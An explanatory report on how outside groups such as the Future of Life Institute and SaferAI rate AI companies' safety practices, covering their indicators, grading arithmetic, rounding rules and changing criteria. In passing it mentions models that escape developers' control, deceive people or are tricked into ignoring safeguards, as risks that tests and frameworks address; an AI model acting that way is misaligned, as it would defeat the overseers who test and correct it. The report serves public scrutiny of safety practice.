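# Independent safety ratings of AI companies as a check on reputation

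## What can a rating show that a company's reputation cannot?

AI safety ratings are scores or grades that outside groups publish on the companies building the most capable AI systems. Raters look at whether a company tests new models for harmful abilities before release, whether it lets outsiders check those tests, how it treats employees who report problems, and what it has promised to do if a model proves too dangerous to sell. Most of the harms they consider are severe, such as AI help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or systems that escape their developers' control. Raters have no legal powers, so their grades matter only to the extent that job-seekers, customers, investors, reporters and legislators pay attention to them.

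Without a rating, most of those people would rely on a reputational proxy, which means using a company's general reputation for caring about safety in place of evidence about what it does. There are decent reasons to do this, since much safety work happens out of public view and the companies decide what to disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on public documents and a questionnaire, which four of the nine companies did not return. The institute's staff concede that they cannot assess, for example, what companies spend on guarding model weights, the files of learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model.

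Even a company's public safety policies take a lot of work to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French nonprofit SaferAI, checked the written policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. That came to 780 judgments, each with its own score and reasoning. An engineer weighing a job offer or a hospital choosing a chatbot is not going to do that.

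### Anthropic's name and what stands behind it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the strongest reputation for safety of any AI company. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has always presented safety as part of its purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalls working on AI's risks as early as 2016 and argues that their size depends heavily on the choices of the people who build the technology. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic also forfeited a Pentagon contract when it refused a demand for unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

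Anthropic was also the first company to publish a safety framework, a kind of document that much of the rating work relies on. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will find and limit severe risks from its most advanced models. Typically, the company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as being able to give someone with an undergraduate science degree significant help in making a biological weapon. It commits to testing for those abilities and lists the protections it will add when a model comes close to having them, such as tighter security against theft or filters that block dangerous requests. Many frameworks also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if the company cannot make it safe enough.

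METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve had set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development.

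Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and describes it as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company has revised the policy often, reaching version 3.4 in July 2026.

### How a good name misleads

Those revisions show how a company's reputation can outlast the practice that earned it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) summarized the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures in place to keep the risk acceptably low. In February 2026, with version 3.0, the company dropped its promise to do this regardless of what competitors do. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following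 them unilaterally". Anthropic makes a serious argument for the change, which is that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But anyone who formed an opinion of Anthropic in 2023 and never looked at the policy again would be trusting a promise the company no longer makes in that form.

A company can also do more than its written policy promises. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause came nine months after version 3.0 of the company's policy, and someone who had read only that policy might well not have expected it.

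A good reputation in one area can also lead people to trust a company in others. The RSP deals with catastrophic risk, and Anthropic handles its other concerns in separate documents. A customer who hears that the company is careful about biological weapons learns nothing about how it protects user data, how it treats whistleblowers, or which armed forces it supplies. The expert panel behind the 2026 index criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements".

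The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI conflicted with the companies' commercial behaviour and what they supported in legislation. It concluded that stated commitments did not reliably show what companies did in practice.

A rater splits "safety" into indicators, which are individual practices such as outside testing before release, and collects evidence on each. Readers can then see that a company does well on one indicator and badly on another, and can dispute either finding. The evidence also has a date, which a reputation lacks. The evidence for the 2026 index ends on 3 June, so that edition doesn't cover Anthropic's November pause.

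These ratings are not audits, because no outside party examines the companies' internal records. The institute's staff say they have to assume that official reports are truthful, and Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect what a company does. The ratings still improve on a general impression by giving readers organised public evidence, but they can't show the work that companies keep private.

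### Rank and absolute grade

Ratings report a company's rank and its absolute grade, which are easy to confuse. The rank is its place relative to the other companies rated, while the grade is its score against a fixed standard of adequate practice, whatever the others do.

Suppose an inspector checks four ferry operators against a list of twenty precautions and considers fifteen the minimum for carrying passengers. The operators score nine, seven, six and two. A traveller who has to cross tonight should pick the first, because it is the best of the four. But it is still six points below the minimum, and a harbour authority needs to know that when deciding whether anyone should sail. If the scores a year later are seven, five, four and one, the order is the same but every boat is more dangerous. If instead the second operator rises to twelve while the first stays at nine, the first loses its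 lead even though its boats are as safe as before.

A reputation is like a vague ranking. People call a company "the safe one" when they mean that it seems safer than its rivals, and they can easily come to believe that it is safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes at length about AI companies, distinguishes the two claims in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). The post credits the company with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, but calls that culture inadequate and observes that one can be the best of the alternatives "and insufficient to meet the moment". The 2026 index reached a similar result, ranking Anthropic first but giving it a C+, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported.

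An absolute grade depends on where the rater sets the standard. SaferAI adapts its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural for a field as young as AI risk management. Even a reader who thinks the standard is too high can learn something from how far below it each company falls.

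### Three ratings and a forerunner

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, publishes the AI Safety Index. Since 2024 it has asked a panel of outside experts to give the leading developers letter grades in six areas, including testing, current harms, and plans for keeping control of future systems.

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. Its founder, Siméon Campos, said in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) that the aim was a clear standard for how companies handle risk. Later editions of the ratings grade what companies have written in their safety frameworks.

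Zach Stein-Perlman created AI Lab Watch on his own and launched it in April 2024. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* describes the project as unfunded and unaffiliated with any organisation. The project listed actions that AI companies could take to avert catastrophe and scored each company on what it was publicly known to be doing.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a newer index with a confusingly similar name on 1 December 2026, in *Toward a safer future* (2026). Unlike the three ratings above, which grade companies, this index grades AI models on how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

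Stein-Perlman had taken part in an earlier attempt. On 27 October 2023, shortly before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government published a list of 42 best practices for developers of advanced AI. At its request, six companies released their safety policies the same day. Fifteen researchers then compared the policies with the list. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge published the results in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues. For each practice, a company got two points if its policy met the standard, one if it perhaps did and none if it did not, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked every score. The group converted the percentages into letter grades, with an A starting at 90% and an F meaning anything below 50%.

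| Company | Score | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Controls and audits of training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Had not yet published a safety framework |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Pointed to OpenAI's unfinished framework |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Had not yet published its framework |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting on models and sharing information |
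| Meta | 48% | F | Security of model weights; preventing misuse |

The reasons behind the scores are more useful than the scores. Anthropic did particularly well on the section about scaling up responsibly because it was the only company with a published framework, its first Responsible Scaling Policy, released a month earlier. It lost points on training data mainly because it seems to have misread the government's question as being about users' data. Meta scored low partly because it supports releasing model weights openly, while the standard was built around guarding them. All six companies met the item on conducting safety research, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the government had worded it too loosely.

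The criteria behind Anthropic's 82% were also fairly lenient. Anthropic scored 34% in December 2025 on SaferAI's much more demanding criteria, so the lower score is not evidence that the company's practice declined.

Ratings can be compared over time only if the same rater repeats them using roughly the same standard. The three later ratings have done this to varying degrees, though their lists of items have changed. The AI Safety Index had 42 indicators in its first edition, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and 37 in its fourth. Stein-Perlman rebuilt the AI Lab Watch scorecard from scratch in 2025 and stopped maintaining it that September. The table lists the editions and major updates in order, with the index's dates taken from the Future of Life Institute's website.

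| Date | Rating | Edition | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | AI Lab Watch | First scorecard | Leading developers |
| 2 October 2024 | SaferAI | First ratings | Risk management at leading developers |
| November 2024 | AI Safety Index | 2024 | Six companies, 42 indicators |
| 2025 (archived copy current to 13 July) | AI Lab Watch | Rebuilt scorecard | Seven companies |
| July 2025 | AI Safety Index | Summer 2025 | 33 indicators |
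| 17 July 2025 | SaferAI | Second ratings | Safety frameworks, 65 criteria |
| 15 September 2025 | AI Lab Watch | Last update | Maintenance ends |
| December 2025 | AI Safety Index | Winter 2025 | Eight companies, 35 indicators |
| December 2025 | SaferAI | Study of published frameworks | Twelve companies, 65 criteria |
| July 2026 | AI Safety Index | Summer 2026 | Nine companies, 37 indicators |
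| July 2026 | SaferAI | Update of the online ratings | Safety frameworks |

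## How does the AI Safety Index turn evidence into grades?

The Future of Life Institute's staff choose the companies for its AI Safety Index, decide which practices to examine and collect the evidence. An outside panel then reads that evidence and grades every company in six domains, which are groups of related indicators. The final grades are averages of the panel's grades.

### Companies, indicators and evidence

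The institute wants to cover the developers of the most capable models, along with companies that used to be in that group and are still investing in new models. For the July 2026 edition, staff started from the 11 April rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. They also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. They chose nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and France's Mistral. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in advanced AI. The institute had made the same exception for Meta in December 2025.

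Staff then collect facts on 37 indicators. Six cover risk assessment, including whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders test them. Nine cover current harms, including the privacy of users' data, military use and scores on four public benchmarks of model safety. Four cover the company's safety framework, four cover existential safety, and four cover governance, including three on whistleblowers. The remaining ten cover information sharing, from whether a company publishes the instructions it gives its models to its lobbying on AI laws.

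Staff draw the public evidence from system cards (the reports companies publish about new models), research papers, policies, interviews with company leaders and news stories. They prefer a company's own documents to press coverage, though investigative reporters have found practices that companies had not disclosed.

On 20 April, about six weeks before evidence collection closed, staff also emailed the companies a survey about matters that rarely appear in public documents. Nearly half of the questions concern whistleblowing. The rest cover outside testing before release, the use of new models inside the company, and safety practices and teams. This time the institute also asked about each outside tester's financial and other ties to the company, so that reviewers could judge how independent the testers were. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. xAI did not reply, for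 the first time since the first edition.

Disclosure can help or hurt a company. Google DeepMind and Meta had not published whistleblower policies, but reviewers could still credit them for details in their survey answers or related documents. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its internal use of models. It said testers had not finished until after a period of broad internal use, and the institute listed that as a gap.

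### What the reviewers read

Staff arrange all this in grading sheets. One of the risk assessment sheets covers the indicator "Dangerous Capability Evaluations", which is about whether a company tests a model before release for abilities such as helping to make weapons, hacking, improving itself or deceiving people. The sheet opens with a definition and a short explanation of why such tests matter. It then gives the parts of the EU's code of practice and of Californian, New York and Illinois legislation that deal with similar tests. Staff include these as background, and reviewers can set a higher or lower standard.

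The rest is a large table with a column for each company's main model and a row for each kind of danger. The row on biological and chemical weapons comes to roughly this:

| Company and model | What the company concluded | Evidence on the sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Unsure whether it passes the threshold for known weapons, so strong protections apply; below the threshold for new ones | Five kinds of test, including attempts by nine biologists and two chemists to get dangerous help |
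| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | "High" capability, below "Critical" | Nine items, including 350 virology questions and tests by outside groups |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the company's alert threshold | Question sets, expert scenarios, early results from a laboratory trial, outside testing |
| Meta, Muse Spark | "High risk" without protections, "moderate or lower" with them | Tests of scientific knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting and scientific work as an agent |
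| xAI, Grok 4.1 | No risk level | Tests on five topics, including failed experiments and genetic cloning |
| Z.ai, GLM 5 | None | No details of any evaluation |
| DeepSeek V4, Alibaba Cloud Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | None | None |

Staff do not score companies on the sheet, but they sometimes comment on what a company has published. In the row on hacking, for instance, they record that Z.ai's model scored 43.2% on a test of finding software flaws, and add that the company did not run the test to assess risk. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition, staff also labelled the level of detail in each company's disclosures as low, moderate or high. In 2026 they described the tests at greater length and left the judging to the panel.

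A reviewer has to decide how much better nine items are than five, whether the tests were any good, and how all this compares with the other five indicators in the domain. In July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+, xAI a D- and the other four an F. Two reviewers called OpenAI's tests the broadest. One praised Anthropic's tests of misaligned behaviour and of the ability to do AI research unaided. The four companies that got an F had given reviewers almost nothing to read. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would get the same grade. The institute concedes that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice.

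### Seven reviewers and no fixed weights

The July 2026 panel had seven members. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley all research AI or machine learning. Robert Trager directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, Yi Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each member grades only the domains that match their expertise, from A+ to F, and can add reasons and recommendations.

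The grading scales in the sheets describe fixed levels of performance, so all nine companies could in principle get an A. Six of the nine got an F in existential safety.

Within a domain, each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts. One reviewer explained in July 2025 that they had put most weight in safety frameworks on how companies treat and govern risks, because understanding a risk is of little use if nobody has the power to act on it. In July 2026 the panel explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral were also pursuing defence work.

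There is a decent case for letting experts weight the indicators themselves. Five of the ten information-sharing indicators record only whether a company took part in some voluntary effort, such as signing the EU's code of practice. Equal weights would make those five worth half the grade, and an expert may reasonably think they deserve much less. But two reviewers who agree on every fact can then give different grades. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed, or whether one harsh or generous grader changed a result.

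### From six letters to one score

The index uses the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a company's score in each domain, then averages the six domain scores for the overall score. The four indicators on existential safety therefore count as much in total as the ten on information sharing. Raising the score in one domain by a full letter, such as from C to B, adds about 0.17 to the overall score.

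Averaging OpenAI's published letter grades for July 2026 does not produce its overall score. The grades are C+, C, C+, D+, C and B-, or 2.3, 2.0, 2.3, 1.3, 2.0 and 2.7. Their average is 2.10, but the institute gives OpenAI 2.28.

The Future of Life Institute probably rounds domain scores down when it converts them to letters, but uses the unrounded scores to calculate the overall result. Its July 2026 report gives only letters for the domains, so outsiders can't reproduce the overall calculation exactly. The December 2025 report gives both scores and letters, which show how the rounding works. In that report, Google DeepMind got a C+ for risk assessment with a score of 2.68, just short of the 2.7 that a B- is worth. All 48 domain scores in the report fit the rule that a company gets a letter only if its score reaches that letter's full value.

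If the same rule applied in July 2026, each of OpenAI's letter grades covers a range of possible scores. The table gives the lowest score in each range and the score where the next higher grade starts.

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 letter | Letter starts at | Next letter starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 3.00 (B) | C+ | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Current harms | 1.77 (C-) | C | 2.0 | 2.3 |
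| Safety frameworks | 2.55 (C+) | C+ | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | 1.00 (D) | D+ | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Governance and accountability | 2.54 (C+) | C | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Information sharing | 3.00 (B) | B- | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Average | 2.31 (C+) | C | 2.10 | 2.45 |

If the institute always rounds down to a letter, OpenAI's overall score could lie anywhere from 2.10 to just under 2.45, and its actual score of 2.28 is almost exactly in the middle. The other eight companies also have overall scores higher than the average of their letters, as one would expect from rounding down. Rounding to the nearest letter could produce OpenAI's 2.28 only if all six of its domain scores were at the very top of their ranges.

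This shows only that the published numbers are consistent with the July arithmetic, not that the arithmetic is right. But the institute's record is good. It published domain scores in both of its 2025 editions, and their averages match all fifteen overall scores to within a hundredth of a point.

### What the cut-offs do

The same rounding applies to the overall grade. Anthropic's score of 2.66 in July 2026 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C when its score dropped by 0.03, from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026. Google DeepMind's score dropped by 0.07 over the same period, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C.

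Letter grades can distort a trend across several editions. Over the last three, OpenAI's score rose from 2.10 to 2.31 and then dipped to 2.28, so the company kept nearly all of its gain. Its letter grades were C, C+ and C, which make it look as if the company lost the whole gain.

Neighbouring grades are mostly 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, but a D- is worth 0.7 and an F is worth 0. A reviewer's choice between a D- and an F therefore affects the average about twice as much as a choice between a C and a C+. In July 2025, OpenAI got an F for existential safety with a score of 0.67, while Google DeepMind got a D- with 0.77.

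How much a 0.03 difference in scores matters depends partly on how many reviewers graded each domain. The institute doesn't publish that number, but the decimals suggest it. Every letter grade is worth a whole number of tenths, so the average of three reviewers' grades, rounded to two decimals, must end in 0, 3 or 7. In December 2025, all eight companies' scores for current harms did, including 2.43 for Anthropic, 1.77 for OpenAI and 0.57 for xAI. Three of the eight panelists probably graded that domain, the minimum the institute allowed. The July 2025 edition seems to have had even fewer reviewers per domain. Outside existential safety, all 35 of its domain scores were multiples of 0.05, as averages of two reviewers' grades would be.

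If a domain has three reviewers, one reviewer changing a C to a B would raise a company's overall score by 0.06, about twice the drop that removed the plus from OpenAI's grade. The gaps of 0.38 between Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2026 and 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta are much harder to attribute to one reviewer's judgment. A difference of a few hundredths, between companies or between editions, is best treated as no difference.

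### Mistakes in the July 2026 report

The Future of Life Institute made a few errors in writing up its results. The paragraph on overall rankings lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+, while the scorecard just below lists it as a C. The scorecard is right, since a C+ starts at 2.3 and the institute's website also lists a C. The paragraph closely follows one from December 2025, when OpenAI's 2.31 did earn a C+, so somebody probably updated the score and didn't change the grade.

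The institute states in its key findings and on its website that no company "exceeds C-" in existential safety. This is literally true, but the best grade in that domain was a D+. Smaller errors include a reference to "eight companies" followed by nine names, and a survey listed as having 35 questions in the text but 34 in the table of contents.

None of this changes a score, but the two errors about grades are in the summary passages that a hurried reader is most likely to copy, so the scorecard is safer to quote.

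### Four editions, four versions of the test

The Future of Life Institute announced the first edition of the index on 11 December 2024 in *Major AI Companies Have 'Significant Gaps' in Safety Measures* (Hardin, 2024). For that edition, it asked seven experts to grade six companies. It has changed the companies, the indicators and the panel in every edition since.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers |
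|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 42 | Seven |
| July 2025 | DeepSeek joins | 33 | Six: Dylan Hadfield-Menell joins, Yoshua Bengio and Atoosa Kasirzadeh leave |
| December 2025 | Alibaba Cloud joins | 35: two out, four in | Eight: Sharon Li and Yi Zeng join |
| July 2026 | Mistral joins | 37: two in | Seven: Robert Trager joins, Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman leave |

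New companies matter least. Reviewers grade against fixed standards, so Mistral's arrival shouldn't affect any other company's grade, and it came last, so it didn't push any company down the ranking. Ranks in the middle of the table can change easily because the scores are close together. In December 2025, xAI, Z.ai and Meta came fourth, fifth and sixth with 1.17, 1.12 and 1.10. Meta climbed to fourth in July 2026. A rise of 0.08 would have been enough to take it past both of the others' December scores, though its score rose by 0.22 and xAI's fell by almost half.

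Changes to the indicators are a bigger problem. The largest came between the first two editions, when the institute cut the list from 42 indicators to 33 and shortened its survey. Anthropic came first in December 2024 with a C, according to the United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*, and got a C+ in July 2025. Because the indicators and survey also changed, the higher grade is weak evidence that the company improved.

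The December 2025 changes kept most indicators but altered what some of the domains measure. (The institute wrote that it had kept 32 of 34 indicators, but the July 2025 list has 33, of which 31 remained.) Staff dropped two one-off tests of how well models resist attacks, because nobody could repeat them on newer models. They added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and three indicators on voluntary commitments. They also moved lobbying from governance to information sharing. In July 2025 the panel had marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on governance for lobbying against AI safety laws. In December all three companies' governance scores rose: OpenAI's from 1.70 to 2.54, Google DeepMind's from 1.00 to 1.80 and Meta's from 0.85 to 1.28. Some of the improvement was probably real, since Google DeepMind had shared details of its whistleblower policy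 for the first time, but some may only reflect that reviewers were now counting lobbying under information sharing.

The Chinese companies' scores raise a similar doubt. In July 2025 the institute described its method as "rather Western-centric", because it rewarded voluntary disclosure even when a company's government already regulated it. From December 2025, staff gave reviewers a briefing on Chinese AI rules with each domain. In that edition, DeepSeek's score for information sharing rose from 0 to 1.74, and its overall score from 0.37 to 1.02. Reviewers did credit the company with helping to write national standards, and its employees had become more outspoken about risk, but its conduct alone seems unlikely to explain such a large rise in under five months. By July 2026 its overall score had fallen to 0.47, although reviewers still received the briefing.

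In July 2026, staff added indicators on major safety incidents and military use to the current harms category. Reviewers used them to lower the grades of companies with otherwise good benchmark results, so a current-harms grade from 2026 covers more than a 2025 grade does.

Risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety have kept the same indicators since July 2025, so they are the best places to look for real change. Even there, some of the panelists have changed, although Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell have served on all four panels, and the companies' models are new each time. But some changes in the grades are too large to dismiss. Between December 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI's grade for risk assessment fell from a B to a C+, a drop of more than 0.3. Its overall score barely changed, because better grades for current harms and existential safety made up for most of that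 drop. OpenAI still moved from second to first in risk assessment, ahead of Anthropic, because Anthropic's score fell further.

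## How does SaferAI score a company's written safety policy?

SaferAI rates many of the same companies as the AI Safety Index, but it uses a published formula instead of a panel's judgment. Its researchers score each company's safety framework on 65 criteria and combine the scores using public weights. A reader who disagrees with a score or weight can change it and recalculate the total, which isn't possible with the index's confidential grades. However, SaferAI's current method is much narrower than the index's because it covers only what a company has committed to in its framework.

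### Standards from aviation and nuclear power

SaferAI pointed out in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not explicitly refer to risk management practices in other industries. It combined those industries' methods with what AI companies were already doing and turned the result into a rating.

Under SaferAI's approach, a company first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. One example SaferAI gives is a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. Nobody can measure that chance directly in an unreleased model, so the company works out step by step how the harm could happen and chooses things it can measure instead. A key risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, shows when a model has become dangerous. A key control indicator, such as how often people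 succeed in tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards, shows whether the protections are good enough. If the model is too dangerous for its protections, the company stops development until it has improved them.

Most frameworks contain only parts of this. OpenAI, for instance, counts a harm as severe if it would kill or badly injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. But it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept, so SaferAI gave it only 10% on whether its risk tolerance includes probabilities.

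### From a five-point scale to percentages

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, used a scale from 0 to 5, with labels from "very weak" to "strong". A company needed more than 4 to be rated strong, and SaferAI found that all of them were far below that. Chow reported that xAI did worst. SaferAI based these ratings on everything the companies had published, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models.

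In July 2025 SaferAI switched to percentages and began scoring only safety frameworks, for three reasons. First, a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a research paper may describe something a company did once. Anthropic, for example, described in 2022 how it had people probe its models for unexpected dangers, but outsiders can't tell from that paper whether it still does so. Second, large companies publish far more than small ones, which could earn them credit for volume. Third, reports on new models vary so much in detail, even within one company, that SaferAI couldn't score them consistently.

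SaferAI's 2024 and 2025 scores can't be converted into each other because SaferAI looked at different evidence each year. For example, 2 out of 5 in 2024 is not equivalent to 40% in 2025.

The percentage scale has seven steps:

| Score | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the practice |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement |
| 25% | Some sign of planning, with few details |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
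| 75% | Substantial detail and only minor gaps |
| 90% | Excellent, comprehensive treatment |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described a score of 100% as exemplary implementation of safety measures. SaferAI's descriptions of the higher scores also mention implementation, but its researchers see only the written framework, so a high score means that a company has described a practice well and committed to it. Of the 780 scores in SaferAI's study of twelve companies, only one is 100%, for Anthropic's commitment to repeat its tests both at set times and whenever the computing power behind a model has grown by a set amount.

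One researcher gave the initial scores for most criteria, and a second gave those for governance. Two others then checked that the reasoning was sound and that companies were treated equally. SaferAI published more than 100,000 words of explanation, including the passages from each framework that led to a score.

### Four dimensions

The criteria fall into four dimensions, and each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. The examples below come from the twelve-company study.

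| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a criterion | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers and working out how they could lead to harm | The company justifies leaving out any widely recognised risk | 50% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is acceptable and setting thresholds to match | The company describes its risk tolerance, at least in words, for every risk | 75% (Meta) |
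| Risk treatment | Protecting models and checking that the protections keep working | The company commits to testing at regular intervals | 100% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | Deciding who makes, challenges and checks decisions about risk | A committee of managers meets regularly to deal with risk | 90% (G42) |

G42 is an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. SaferAI helped it write its framework, which the study discloses.

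Each dimension counts equally, regardless of how many criteria it contains. Risk identification has nine criteria and risk treatment has 21, so a criterion in risk identification counts, on average, more than twice as much as one in risk treatment.

### One score, worked from the bottom up

The Future of Life Institute has reproduced SaferAI's July 2025 scores and weights for five companies, so readers can follow the arithmetic. SaferAI gave Anthropic 50% for covering the risks that researchers have written about, and 10% for justifying the ones it left out. Each counts for half, so Anthropic got 30% for its handling of known risks.

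Handling known risks is one of three parts of risk identification. Another is having a process for discovering risks that nobody has thought of yet, for which Anthropic got 0%. The third is risk modelling, which means setting out how a danger could turn into harm. Anthropic got 41% for this part, a weighted average of 50% for publishing risk models, 40% for its method and 25% for having outsiders check the models. The first two of these scores count for 40% each and the last for 20%.

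| Part of risk identification | Anthropic's score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known risks | 30% | 40% | 12.0 |
| Unknown risks | 0% | 20% | 0.0 |
| Risk modelling | 41% | 40% | 16.4 |
| Risk identification | 28% | | 28.4 |

Since risk identification is a quarter of the total, the 28% supplied about 7 points of Anthropic's overall 35%.

By the same arithmetic, if Anthropic had explained its omissions well enough to raise that 10% to 75%, its score for risk identification would have gone up by 13 points and its overall score by a little over 3. It could have done this by adding a few pages of reasoning to its framework, without changing how it tests or protects its models. The reasoning might still be useful, because a company that has to defend leaving out a risk may decide that the omission isn't justified.

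Some commitments that sound important have very little effect on a company's overall score. None of the twelve companies in the study promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference, and all scored 0% on that criterion. A perfect promise would add less than 0.2 points overall, because the criterion sits several levels down in a lightly weighted part of risk treatment. The criterion on halting development when protections fall short is worth 3.25 points, so a company with 50% on it could delete its pause commitment and lose only about 1.6 points.

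SaferAI based these weights on its own view of what matters for managing risk. Changes in pause commitments or independent testing would barely affect the overall score, so the scores for those criteria are more useful to someone who cares mainly about them.

### What companies could gain by copying one another

SaferAI also calculates what an imaginary company would score if it adopted the best commitment that any real company has made on each criterion. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes SaferAI's description of its ratings, which put this score at 53% in 2025. In the twelve-company study it was 54%, three times the median company's 18%.

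The composite would include Amazon's detailed security measures, the board-level risk committee described by the South Korean company Naver, OpenAI's internal group of safety advisers, and Anthropic's testing schedule. Companies have already put all these commitments in writing, so it is hard to argue that no company could make them. SaferAI suggests that low scores may partly reflect what companies have chosen to adopt.

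A reasonable objection to the composite is that on 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge in their study that companies further from the frontier may face less pressure to carry out what they promise, which makes ambitious promises easier to make. A company can easily adopt a rule about halting development if it doesn't expect to build a model that triggers it. The composite shows that some company was willing to write each commitment, but this is weaker evidence that a leading developer could keep all of them at once.

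Even the composite scores only 54% overall. It scores 75% in risk governance, where the median is 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies mostly need to adopt existing practices in this area. The composite scores only 39% in risk analysis and evaluation. No company states its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none sets a figure for how often its safeguards may fail. Companies can't close these gaps by copying one another, and some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

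Stelling and colleagues give the composite as 54% in their summary and results but 51% in their discussion and conclusion. The lower figure seems to be a mistake, because the composite's scores in the four dimensions (47%, 39%, 54% and 75%) average 54%. Replacing the 39% with 28%, the best score any single company got for risk analysis and evaluation, gives an average of 51%.

### Different scores for the same framework

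Stelling and colleagues write that they keep their method fixed so that readers can track companies over time, but the criteria changed between the July 2025 ratings and the study. SaferAI checked in July whether companies had defined a risk tolerance for "most" risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), but in the study it checked whether they had defined one for "all" risks. It also cut the criteria for risk identification from twelve to nine, mainly by merging several on the search for unknown dangers.

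| Company | Risk identification, July 2025 | Risk identification, study | Risk analysis and evaluation, July 2025 | Risk analysis and evaluation, study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28% | 26% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 32% | 34% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 17% | 22% | 31% | 21% |
| Meta | 33% | 23% | 36% | 27% |
| xAI | 5% | 22% | 31% | 21% |

All five companies' scores for risk analysis and evaluation fell, though Stelling and colleagues mention only Google DeepMind and xAI updating their frameworks during the analysis. The other three scores most likely fell because SaferAI had become stricter. Its judgment may also have shifted, since Meta's score for publishing risk models fell from 90% to 50% even though that criterion had hardly changed.

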